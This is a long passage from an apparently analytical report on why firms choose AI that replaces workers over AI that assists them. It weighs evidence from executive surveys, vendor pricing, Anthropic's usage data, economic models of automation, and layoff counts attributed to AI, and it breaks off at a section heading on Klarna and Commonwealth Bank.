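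The question was about when a gain appears in the accounts, though, not whether it comes from replacing or assisting people. An automation project with large upfront costs could suffer in the same way as a training programme.

The executives' motives matter because a board can change a bonus scheme more easily than it can change the stock market. More than 80% of them agreed that meeting earnings targets helped maintain or raise the share price, and over three-quarters cited managers' reputation outside the company. Employees' bonuses mattered much less. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive told the researchers. Weakening bonus incentives, as the multitask model recommends, would not remove that fear.

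Graham and colleagues also point out that boards approve projects but don't usually see the ones managers reject. If a division's managers turn down a promising AI assistant because they cannot forecast a saving, the directors may never learn that anyone proposed it.

Only about 10% of the people the researchers approached answered the survey, and executives may not do what they say they would. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Later research that Graham and colleagues cite found that investors had stopped paying a premium for companies that exactly met analysts' forecasts. The answers are good evidence that finance chiefs worried about reported earnings in 2003, but weaker evidence of how they choose between AI projects now.

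### Share prices after job cuts

A company that cuts jobs can give investors a precise forecast. According to CBS News, HP said in a November 2025 earnings announcement that it expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs as part of a wider effort to raise productivity with AI. It expected the restructuring to save $1 billion by the end of its 2028 financial year.

Investors do not seem to reward companies consistently for announcing job cuts linked to AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investment and job cuts by American public companies over five years. Share prices barely moved on average after the AI-linked job cuts were announced, and in more than half of cases the response was negative or close to zero. The payments company Block was an exception, as its shares jumped.

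TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) reports a count by the broadcaster CNBC of 23 large American companies that had announced AI-related cuts. Share prices fell at only 13 of them (56%), by an average of 25%. A fall of that size is too large to blame on job cuts alone, since a company that is cutting staff may also have lost customers or given investors other bad news.

Investors can respond differently to companies that make similar announcements on the same day. On 7 May 2026, three technology companies announced large cuts and linked them directly to AI. One of them, the freelancing platform Upwork, was dismissing about a quarter of its staff. Saifutdinova, a reporter for the news site Oninvest, wrote that some share prices fell sharply, while elsewhere investors welcomed the cost-cutting.

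These results count against the idea that a manager can raise the share price by replacing people with AI, but they do not show that managers have stopped trying. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice value to raise reported earnings even though investors are not fooled, so managers can feel the pressure without gaining any lasting reward. Stein also warned against judging managers' choices by share-price reactions. Jensen had argued that share prices rose when companies announced investments, so managers were not neglecting investment. Stein replied that managers who demand very high returns announce only their best projects, so investors should welcome those announcements even when managers invest too little.

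Investors can also infer more from a job-cut announcement than the saving. A cut may reveal that the company expects weak sales, which would lower the share price even if the saving were genuine. Or the company may mention AI to make an ordinary cut sound forward-looking. 560 The Answer's news story *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* observes that companies' explanations are often vague, and that it is hard to tell whether AI is the real cause or a message for Wall Street. On the day Cisco reported record quarterly revenue, it also announced that it would cut nearly 4,000 jobs.

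Ma thinks the muted response reflects hidden costs. He and his colleagues also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs discourages people from using AI well, although unproductive companies may simply have unhappier staff. If Ma is right, a firm that uses AI to replace some workers can gain less from using it to assist the others. The budget illustration leaves out this cost, so it would understate the firm's loss.

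### Prices set beside a wage

Vendors can make a saving easier to report by choosing what they charge for. They have often sold business software by the seat, at a fixed fee for each employee who uses it. Some vendors of AI agents instead charge for each customer query the agent resolves, or sell a "digital worker" that does a job for a yearly fee. A buyer can compare either price directly with the cost of employing a person.

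Suppose a support desk employs ten people at $60,000 each, and they resolve 100,000 queries a year, so each query costs $6 in wages. A vendor offers to resolve half of the queries for $1.50 each. The firm would pay the vendor $75,000 a year and could cut five jobs that cost $300,000, for a saving of $225,000 and a return on investment of 300%. The vendor can fit this calculation on one slide. If the firm kept all ten people, it would still pay the vendor $75,000 but would have no saving to report.

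Another vendor offers the ten employees an assistant for $1,000 a seat. If it makes them 15% faster, as in the study of support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, it frees about 13% of their time, worth $78,000 in wages. The return would be 680%, but the gain is a soft saving spread across ten people. The buyer also has no obvious wage to compare with the price of a seat. At these invented prices, the assistant returns more per dollar spent, while the agent offers a larger total saving that is easier to report, so a firm could reasonably choose either.

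How a vendor charges also affects what it wants its customers to do. A vendor that charges by the seat loses revenue when a customer cuts staff, whereas one that charges by the query earns more when its software handles queries that people used to handle. If vendors switch to charging by the query, they will have more reason to promote replacing staff with software.

Paying per resolved query lowers the buyer's risk on an unfamiliar product, because the vendor earns nothing when its agent fails. But the contract has to define a resolved query, which raises the multitask problem again. If a query counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, the vendor collects a fee for customers who gave up. Suppose one in ten of the 50,000 queries comes back to an employee, at a cost of $6 each in wages. The saving falls by $30,000, but the vendor need not report this. A better contract would withhold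 the fee if the customer returned within, say, a week.

Vendors could also charge for the results of assistance, perhaps by taking a share of the extra sales a sales team makes with an AI tool. To work out the fee, though, both sides would have to agree on how much the team would have sold without the tool. Sassone found the same difficulty with forecasts of revenue from office computers.

In *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026), Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, predicts that more companies will put AI agents on their organisation charts. A budget holder who sees an agent and an employee listed together will find it natural to compare their costs. Ahuja also expects employees to train and deploy the agents, and comparing an agent's fee with a salary would leave out that work.

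### Spending approved without a forecast

People who approve spending do not always insist on gains they can record. A board afraid of falling behind its rivals may buy AI tools for all employees without a business case, much as firms in Sassone's day exempted experimental systems from needing one. Fortune reports that companies are spending more than ever on AI, although most executives have yet to see it raise productivity. Much of that money would not have been spent if finance departments had paid only for gains they could find in the accounts.

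The demand for figures may come after a firm has bought the software. Ma argues that once managers have invested heavily in AI, they come under pressure to show a return, and cutting jobs is a quick way to produce one. A firm might buy an AI assistant because its competitors had, find no benefit in its accounts after a year, and then dismiss some of the people who use it. The firm would have started with augmentation and switched to replacement when it had to justify the expense.

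Rising prices would bring that moment sooner. Shelagh Glaser, finance chief of the chip-design software company Synopsys, said at the conference Rogelberg covered that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't", and that the company was now very deliberate about what it bought.

Ma also found that some companies cut jobs before they invested in AI, to free up money for it. This motive differs from wanting to report a return, because a firm short of cash might cut jobs even if it could measure the benefits of assistance perfectly.

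Executives sometimes turn down automation whose savings would be easy to record. *CFOs Slash Hiring to Fund AI* (Noto, 2026) quotes Alok Ajmera, who runs the finance-software company Prophix, as saying that finance chiefs are comfortable using AI for reports, commentary and analysis but "extraordinarily uncomfortable" letting it change the accounts themselves. The saving from replacing a bookkeeper is as easy to record as any other, but an error in the accounts could cost far more. Finance chiefs understand that risk well because the work is their own, and they may be less cautious about automating a department whose mistakes they rarely see.

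Ajmera's company hired more engineers in 2026 than in 2025, even though AI had made each engineer more efficient. Ajmera sells software to finance departments and has an interest in reassuring them, but the example is plausible, because a firm with more work than its engineers can do may gain more by hiring than by cutting staff.

Growth in revenue is also easy to report, and investors care about it. Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president, described how the company measures employees' use of AI, beginning with how many have adopted it and ending with results such as time saved. Zorn put one measure above all of these: "The ultimate KPI is revenue growth." (A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a figure that managers use to judge success.)

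In *Growth vs. Margins*, Aghion and Stein (2008) describe a multitask problem in which a manager chooses between raising sales and raising the profit on each sale, for instance by cutting costs. A manager who cares about the current share price will favour growth when investors pay most attention to it. Investors have reason to watch growth more closely when they know a firm is pursuing it, so the manager's choice and investors' attention can reinforce each other. On this account, investor pressure pushes firms toward AI that replaces staff when investors are watching costs, and may push them toward AI that helps staff sell more when investors are watching sales.

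Investors can reward higher revenue without knowing which tool produced it, but a budget holder deciding whether to renew a tool's licence needs to know what that tool contributed. The preference for recorded savings is therefore probably strongest where firms approve AI one project at a time.

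## Which uses of AI firms fund, and why

To show that firms use AI to replace workers more than the true returns justify, a researcher would ideally compare what firms spend on automation and on augmentation with what each brings in. Firms seldom publish these figures, and many do not keep them, so researchers have asked executives how they would spend a budget, or observed how customers use a vendor's software.

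Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) researched *The GenAI Divide* for Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

### How executives divided $100

For *The GenAI Divide*, researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among departments, because few organisations had separate figures for their spending on generative AI. Sales and marketing received the most. The paper gives their share as about 50% in several places and about 70% in another, and does not explain the difference.

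Challapally and colleagues think executives favoured sales and marketing partly because the results are easy to measure. A sales team can count its product demonstrations or time its replies to emails, and boards already watch similar figures. AI's benefits to lawyers, buyers and accountants are less visible, such as breaching fewer regulations or closing the month's books faster. A vice president of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company said of a tool that would help the team work faster, "how do I quantify that impact?"

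This is direct testimony that managers find assistance hard to justify. But the hypothetical money went toward raising revenue rather than cutting jobs, and Challapally and colleagues believed that executives were neglecting back-office automation, where returns were often higher. If they are right, a preference for measurable results led firms to underfund some kinds of automation, much as it had in 1980s factories.

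The split between departments also gives little indication of how much firms spend on automation and how much on augmentation. A firm could spend the same $50 on software that writes and sends follow-up emails by itself, or on software that ranks potential customers so that a salesperson can decide whom to call.

The measures that executives liked were only proxies for returns. A team can give twice as many demonstrations, for example, without selling anything more. Executives who chose the number of demonstrations over lower back-office costs were passing up a gain that would have appeared in the accounts.

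The evidence is thin. Nobody had to spend the $100, and people who attend industry conferences may be unusually keen on AI. Manufacturers and healthcare providers typically gave sales and marketing very little. Challapally and colleagues also did not test their explanation against others. Marketing departments produce a lot of text, which language models write well, and a clumsy sentence in an advertisement does less harm than a wrong clause in a contract. Executives might have chosen marketing for those reasons even if they could have measured the gains in every department equally well.

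### The 95% failure figure

The underlying figures in *The GenAI Divide* are less dramatic than its best-known claim, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% figure refers to tools for a specific task, such as reviewing contracts, and includes the 40% of organisations that had never looked into such a tool. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%.

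The result also depends on how success is defined. Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day would have failed this test if nobody had mentioned it. General-purpose chatbots did much better, but the researchers thought they mainly helped individuals and did not raise profits. The claim that organisations using these chatbots got no return assumes that their soft savings were worth nothing.

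The research also ended in mid-2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since, so the figure is a poor guide to how many projects fail now.

### Savings from outside the payroll

The largest savings recorded in *The GenAI Divide* came from ending contracts with other companies. Some organisations saved $2 million to $10 million a year by dropping outside firms that handled customer service or processed documents. Others spent 30% less on creative agencies, and a financial company saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. Challapally and colleagues say these gains came without substantial cuts to the organisations' own staff. But they also report that some companies had cut 5% to 20% of their customer-support and administrative work, and that executives were reluctant to discuss it.

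An outside contract is an attractive target for a manager who needs a measurable saving, because the invoices stop on a known date and the firm has no severance to pay and no colleagues to dismiss. A newer set of interviews, published in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), describes the same preference for cutting outside spending. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spoke to people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the interviews, reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to come under pressure. Anthropic chose the companies to cover a wide range of businesses, so they do not represent the whole economy.

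A firm can record a saving on outside services by using AI to help its own staff do the work, as the legal team in the earlier example did when it took back its lease reviews. A survey of the firm's payroll would miss any jobs lost at the supplier that used to do that work.

Firms' budgets can also miss augmentation. Only 40% of the companies in *The GenAI Divide* had bought an official subscription to a language model, but people at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. One corporate lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafting even though the firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool. An employee can pay for a $20-a-month subscription without writing a business case. Budget data would include the $50,000 tool but not the lawyer's use of ChatGPT. A firm may appear to favour automation partly because its employees are paying for the augmentation themselves.

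Reorganisation is even harder to classify. According to Anthropic, people at the 58 companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around it. Redistributing work between people and software may automate some of a job's tasks, augment others and create new ones. A finance department would struggle to say how much of the resulting gain came from each change.

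### Firms that count heads

Most firms do not track whether their AI projects reduce headcount, according to surveys by 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global. Firms that bought AI mainly to cut jobs would presumably track those cuts, which suggests that most had other aims. Among respondents from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, 17% said they tracked headcount reduction, and the share was nearly five percentage points higher at larger organisations. The most common measure was the cost of the project itself, followed by cost reduction, process efficiency and employee productivity.

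These figures probably understate firms' interest in replacing people. A firm that tracks cost reduction can cut staff to achieve it without listing headcount as a goal. An engineering manager in healthcare told 451 Research that AI had to be cost-efficient or "offset by savings that we can justify". Still, about four in five organisations surveyed did not officially measure success by the number of jobs removed.

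S&P Global offers two explanations for why larger organisations track headcount more often, neither of which involves a bias in the accounts. Automation brings a higher return when a firm can apply it to more work. Large firms also divide work into specialised jobs that they can eliminate entirely, whereas a small firm's office manager may do the bookkeeping, answer the phone and order supplies.

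In August and September 2024, S&P Global surveyed 766 department heads at American energy, retail and manufacturing firms. Half expected their need for staff to fall by at least 7.5% within a year. Among heads of information technology (IT), the median expected fall was 9.8% for existing work. S&P Global points out that software teams have long tracked their productivity, which makes the value of AI easier to demonstrate. Firms therefore find it easier to expand a pilot in software development than in an area with less tangible goals, such as improving employees' experience.

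So measurement seems to affect which departments get AI, but that is different from affecting whether the AI replaces staff or assists them. A department that measures its work closely should find relatively little difference in how well it can record the gains from each. Yet IT, one of the most closely measured departments, was among those expecting the largest fall in the need for staff.

Other causes could easily hide the effect of the gap. Language models are good at writing code, and a team that needs 9.8% fewer people for its existing work may use the time saved for new projects. But the pattern does little to support the idea that firms replace people mainly where they cannot measure the benefits of helping them.

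### How businesses use Claude

Anthropic (2026) can directly observe how people use Claude. For its Economic Index reports, it uses software to classify samples of their exchanges with Claude. An exchange counts as automated if the user asks for a complete piece of work with little further input. The user might give a single instruction to translate a document, or ask Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. An exchange counts as augmented if the user and Claude work through a task together.

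On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, augmentation accounted for 52% of conversations and automation for 45% in November 2025, the latest month for which Anthropic gives an overall split. Three months earlier, the figures were about 47% and 49%. Anthropic mentioned product changes over those months, including a new ability to create files. If a new feature can shift the split by five points in a quarter, the split is weak evidence of how finance departments approve spending.

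Businesses can also connect their own programs to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests without anyone typing them. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. In the edition of the report covering November, Anthropic found that most API use was still automated.

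Anthropic attributes the 77% to the way an API works, so the figure may not show that firms prefer replacing people. A firm that wants to help its staff write reports can buy them access to the chat service, while a firm that wants to sort a million invoices overnight needs the API. The two products suit different kinds of work, which limits what a comparison of their usage can show.

The classification also covers only the exchange with Claude, not how the answer is used. Suppose a bank's software sends every loan application to Claude for a one-page summary, which a loan officer reads before making a decision. Each request looks fully automated, although the summary helps the officer and replaces nobody. When an employee spends an hour refining a press release with Claude, the exchange counts as augmentation, even if the firm has just ended its contract with a public-relations agency. The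 shares measure exchanges rather than money, hours or jobs, and they cover only one vendor's customers.

The June 2026 edition changed the sampling method and gave no new overall split in its main text. It compared how much users delegated in different Anthropic products, using a five-point scale of how far Claude made its own decisions. Sessions in Claude Code, a programming agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. The median user went through 13 rounds with Claude to produce a blog post in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request from a person.

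Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so a product's design may influence how much people delegate. However, people who want to delegate probably also choose the product that makes it easy.

People stayed involved in the best-paid work even when they delegated parts of it to Claude. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually perform such tasks, and compared the top third by wage with the bottom third. In the top third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. An employer looking only for the largest saving in wages would have wanted people to be less involved in these tasks, because their time costs the most there.

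Anthropic also asked users what they had gained. Most reported working faster (86%), doing a wider range of work (82%) or doing it better (69%), but only 27% said they had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. The respondents were regular Claude users judging their own work, and the earlier trials with programmers show that such judgements can be far off. Still, users reported gains that do not appear in accounts about three times as often as they reported saving money.

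### Other reasons to automate

Even if better data did reveal a tilt toward automation, the cause might be how developers train AI rather than how firms account for returns. To make a model better at programming, a developer can have it attempt a problem many times, run automated tests on each attempt, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Because the tests are automated, the developer can repeat this on an enormous scale. Developers have no such test for whether a manager gave a nervous employee good advice. AI should therefore become reliable first at tasks with checkable answers, and firms are more likely to let AI do a task alone once it is reliable.

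In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research and found that the tasks AI could do or greatly speed up commonly had three properties. Their output could be checked, a person could break them into explicit steps, and a person could divide them into parts while directing the work. But the earlier research also found few tasks that AI could do from start to finish and many that it could help with. Checkable output makes AI more useful as an assistant too, because a person can quickly catch its mistakes. It therefore explains well why AI spread first in software, but less well why firms use AI there to replace people.

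Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and freedom than other tasks. Automating such a task may make the job less attractive, and that loss will not appear in the firm's accounts unless people leave or ask for higher pay.

Firms may also automate a step because AI already does the one next to it. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a person checks only the last in a series of AI steps. Suppose an analyst can fetch some data by hand in 10 minutes, while having AI fetch it and then checking the result would take 15. If AI does nothing else, the analyst should fetch the data by hand. But if AI also performs the analysis, and the analyst always checks the result, letting AI fetch the data requires no extra check. If this adds a 5% chance of having to redo an hour's work, it saves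 10 minutes and adds an average of 3 minutes of rework, so it is now faster to let AI fetch the data.

Demirer and colleagues examined records of how businesses carry out their processes and found that AI was more likely to perform a step in workflows where it also performed the neighbouring ones. A firm that behaves this way may be minimising its true costs, without any bias, but only if the final check catches errors from the earlier steps.

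Wages can make automation profitable for a firm but wasteful for the economy. Economists call the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere a rent. A union contract may create one, and so may an employer that pays extra to discourage people from slacking or leaving. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, showed that firms automate too much whenever:

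cost of the worker to the firm > cost of the machine > value of the worker's output elsewhere

A warehouse clerk might earn $30 an hour but produce only $20 of output an hour in another job. If a machine could do the clerk's work for $25 an hour, installing it would save the firm $5 an hour, but the economy would lose $5 an hour because it would use $25 of resources to free $20 worth of labour. Perfect accounting would not prevent this, because the firm's saving is real.

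Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of automation using American data from 1980 to 2016. Automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than their opportunity cost. Lower costs from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of these jobs cancelled out 60% to 90% of that gain. The estimates depend on their model, and the data end before generative AI arrived. Still, the estimates show that firms can automate too much, on a large scale, for a reason unrelated to measurement.

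Taxes can have a similar effect. American employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65% on most wages and no such tax on software, so an employee with a salary of $60,000 costs $64,590 before benefits. If an AI system could do the whole job for $62,000, the firm would save money by replacing the employee, but only because of the tax. Governments may also let firms deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, which makes machines even cheaper. This matters less when a firm rents AI by the month, because it deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages.

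In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson blames developers as well as tax policy. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers had made imitating people their goal, and so tended to build substitutes for people. Many AI tests still compare the performance of a model working alone with a human standard. A developer who wants a high score on such a test has no reason to build software that helps nurses do their jobs better, and hospitals can't buy that software if nobody builds it.

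A shortage of assistance products could be a serious cause of excess automation only in fields where vendors have neglected such products. Vendors sell plenty of assistants, including Copilot, which the civil servants tested. The shortage explanation does fit the fact that Claude Code's users delegate more than chat users do, even with the same model.

### Why firms often stop short of full automation

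*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and people do the rest. Developers can make a model fairly accurate at moderate cost by adding data and computing power, but each further improvement costs more than the last, and eventually more than the labour it saves.

In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on wages for a task. The table gives invented costs for AI that does various shares of the work. The firm pays wages for the rest, and may be able to share the cost of the AI with other firms that have the same task.

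| Share of the work AI does | Yearly cost of the AI | Total cost, one firm alone | Total cost per firm, 10 firms sharing | Total cost per firm, 100 firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $51,000 | $50,100 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $20,250 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $65,000 | $11,000 | $5,600 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

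A firm that pays for its own system should stop at 80% automation. If ten firms share the cost, each should go to 95%, and if a hundred share it, full automation is cheapest.

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, in which AI interprets images. They identified 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate AI would have to be to do them. Single firms could economically automate work worth about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. That share rose sharply when firms across the economy could use the same system. Firms that adopted a shared system typically used it for the large majority of the task.

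One developer sells the same large language model to thousands of firms, and the resulting lower costs may move those firms closer to full automation over time, even if their accounting is perfect. Li and colleagues still expect partial automation to remain common, because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive.

Partial automation still reduces the labour a task needs, so it can eliminate jobs. It can also look more expensive than full automation in a firm's accounts when it is actually cheaper. Suppose one employee does the task in the table full-time and ten firms share the AI. The cheapest option is for AI to do 95% of the work while the employee does the other 5% and uses the freed time for other work. If that other work is worth what the employee earns for it, the task really costs the firm $11,000, made up of $5,000 for the employee's time and $6,000 for the AI. But the accounts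 show the full salary of $100,000 plus $6,000 for the AI. With full automation, the firm can dismiss the employee, and the accounts show $20,000.

A finance department that counts only recorded costs would choose full automation and lose $9,000 a year without knowing it. Full automation would be the right choice, however, if the employee had nothing else useful to do.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

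Each explanation predicts that automation will be most common in different places.

| Explanation | Where automation should be most common |
|---|---|
| Measurability of returns | Where firms can record saved wages but not the gains from assistance |
| Training on checkable tasks | Where a program can test the output |
| Checking only the last step | Next to steps that AI already performs |
| Worker rents | Where pay most exceeds what workers could earn elsewhere |
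| Taxes | Where governments tax wages much more heavily than software |
| Imitation of people | Where vendors sell mainly substitutes |

Many workplaces fit several rows. For example, software teams produce code that tests can check, and American programmers are well paid. A researcher would need to isolate the effect of measurement by comparing firms that do the same work, pay similar wages, face the same taxes and can buy the same AI, but are under different amounts of pressure to report returns.

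Some companies prepare to sell shares to the public and then withdraw because the stock market has fallen. A researcher could compare them with similar companies that went ahead and now have to report earnings every quarter. If the listed companies let AI work without human review more often, reporting pressure would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the listed companies would also have raised money they could spend on AI.

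A large company could run a cleaner test of how the demand for measurable returns affects its AI purchases by randomly assigning its departments to two rules. Half would have to show a recorded saving before buying AI. The other half could also count gains from assistance, using Kaplan's method of calculating how much those gains would have to be worth for the project to break even. Random assignment would make everything else the same on average, including wages, taxes and the products on offer.

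If the departments under the stricter rule automated more, that alone would not show that firms automate too much, because the other departments might be wasting money on assistants that nobody needed. To find out, the company would have to follow both groups for several years and compare their full costs, including contractors, corrected errors and lost customers. If the loss were as small as in the earlier example of a divided AI budget, the company would need a great many departments to detect it.

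None of the adoption studies compares firms under more pressure to report returns with firms under less. Challapally and colleagues asked executives which departments they would fund, but did not separate firms this way. S&P Global's comparison by size comes a little closer, because large firms are more likely to have shareholders who watch quarterly earnings. But large firms also have more specialised jobs and can spread the cost of automation over more work, and either difference could explain why more of them count the jobs they remove.

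## Job cuts and hiring freezes attributed to AI

If the demand for measurable returns leads firms to replace too many workers, layoffs or hiring should reflect it. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether they reported high returns, modest gains or losses. Companies that cut staff therefore did not report noticeably better returns, even though savings on wages are the easiest gain to record.

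### Layoffs without higher returns

This result does not fit the measurement argument well. In the earlier example of a hundred office staff, a finance department that counted only recorded savings would have reported a return of 150% if the firm cut five posts and −100% if it kept everyone. If the executives in Gartner's survey had calculated returns that way, those who cut jobs should have reported much higher returns than those who did not. Either the executives also counted soft savings, or their cuts were too small to affect returns much, or the cuts cost about as much as they saved.

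Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, told Fortune that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). Her description favours the explanation that the cuts were small. She also said that the companies with the highest returns used AI to make their people more productive.

The survey cannot show whether layoffs raise a company's actual returns, because executives reported the returns themselves. An executive whose company lost customers after a layoff may not have connected the two. The published comparison also records only whether a company cut staff, so a company that dismissed 20 people counts the same as one that dismissed 2,000. The sample of 350 companies is also small for this comparison. If 150 of them had high returns and 200 did not, the margin of error on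 the difference between the shares that had cut staff would be more than eight percentage points.

Gartner included only companies with autonomous technology, and many companies without it may also have cut jobs in 2025. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all companies that cut jobs because of AI.

Poitevin believes that "many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns", which is almost exactly what the measurement argument predicts. This is an experienced analyst's opinion, but Gartner published no figures on motives to support it. Gartner also sells advice on how to use AI well, so it has some incentive to tell executives that layoffs are not enough.

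### How a layoff comes to be counted as AI's

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month, the firm counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

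From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 21% of the total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gives a figure of 54,694 for the same months a year earlier. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, so AI's share grew.

These figures record the reasons employers gave, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that they do not independently measure what caused each cut. A company that merges two departments and gives the remaining staff an AI assistant could attribute the resulting layoffs to restructuring or to AI. Employers gave restructuring as the reason for 128,255 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025. If they had attributed a tenth of those cuts to AI instead, the AI count would have risen by nearly a quarter without any change in who lost a job.

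The monthly counts are also a poor guide to when people lose their jobs. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, fewer than 9,000 from August to October, and then more than twice as many in November alone as in those three months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's count, and some describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

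Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer-products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. They process many claims and policies, which makes their work suitable for automation and their labour costs easy to count. Either factor could help explain why they are citing AI.

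A survey of workers suggests that AI has caused far more job losses than employers have attributed to it. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it. Three percent of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would be nearly five million people, but employers had attributed only 214,218 announced cuts to AI since 2023.

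The announcements miss small employers and unannounced dismissals, so the true number could be well above 214,218. But the survey's 3% represents fewer than 40 people, and employees often don't know why they lost their jobs. Neither figure is good enough to measure displacement, let alone the part caused by how firms count savings.

### Work done now, work expected later and money for AI

Employers can link a layoff to AI for different reasons. AI may already be doing the work, or the employer may expect that it soon will. The savings from the layoff may instead pay for AI, or the layoff may have some other cause. The layoff involves automation only in the first two cases.

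Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 and described the results in Harvard Business Review. About 21% said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Firms therefore seem to have based large cuts far more on expectations of AI than on experience with it. The survey is a year old and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so more firms may now be cutting jobs that AI can do.

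Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports a similar mismatch. In the research firm's 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI was not a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Forrester takes this as a sign that executives were using AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted. That may be true of some, but slowing recruitment is also a sensible response to uncertainty, since an employer who expects to know more in six months can wait and hire then if it needs people.

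Cutting jobs in anticipation of AI is tempting for a manager who has to show results, because the saving appears before the AI has done any work. If a company buys a $200,000 AI system and cuts five jobs with combined wages of $500,000, its accounts show $500,000 less in wages whether the AI took over the work, the remaining staff worked longer hours, or some of the work stopped. The manager can credit the whole $500,000 to AI in every case, because the accounts record the saving but not its cause.

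Some companies cut staff to pay for AI. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash while spending heavily on data centres and other infrastructure. Such cuts are attributable to AI even though it could not necessarily do the work of the employees who were laid off. Noto describes a milder version in finance departments, where a Gartner survey of more than 300 finance executives found that companies were putting more money into AI while fewer chief financial officers planned to add staff.

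OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said AI was also displacing some workers. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told the finance news site CFO Brew that AI layoffs are "the kind of thing investors want to hear", although share prices have not consistently risen after them. Another expert the site interviewed thought many companies were cutting staff in one product area to fund another where they planned to use more AI.

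AI washing would itself result from pressure to report returns, but it changes the explanation for layoffs without increasing their number. If a company would have dismissed 500 people anyway and credits the savings to its AI programme, automation has not displaced anyone. This is a reason not to treat executives' enthusiasm for reporting AI savings as evidence that the reporting caused the cuts.

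### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

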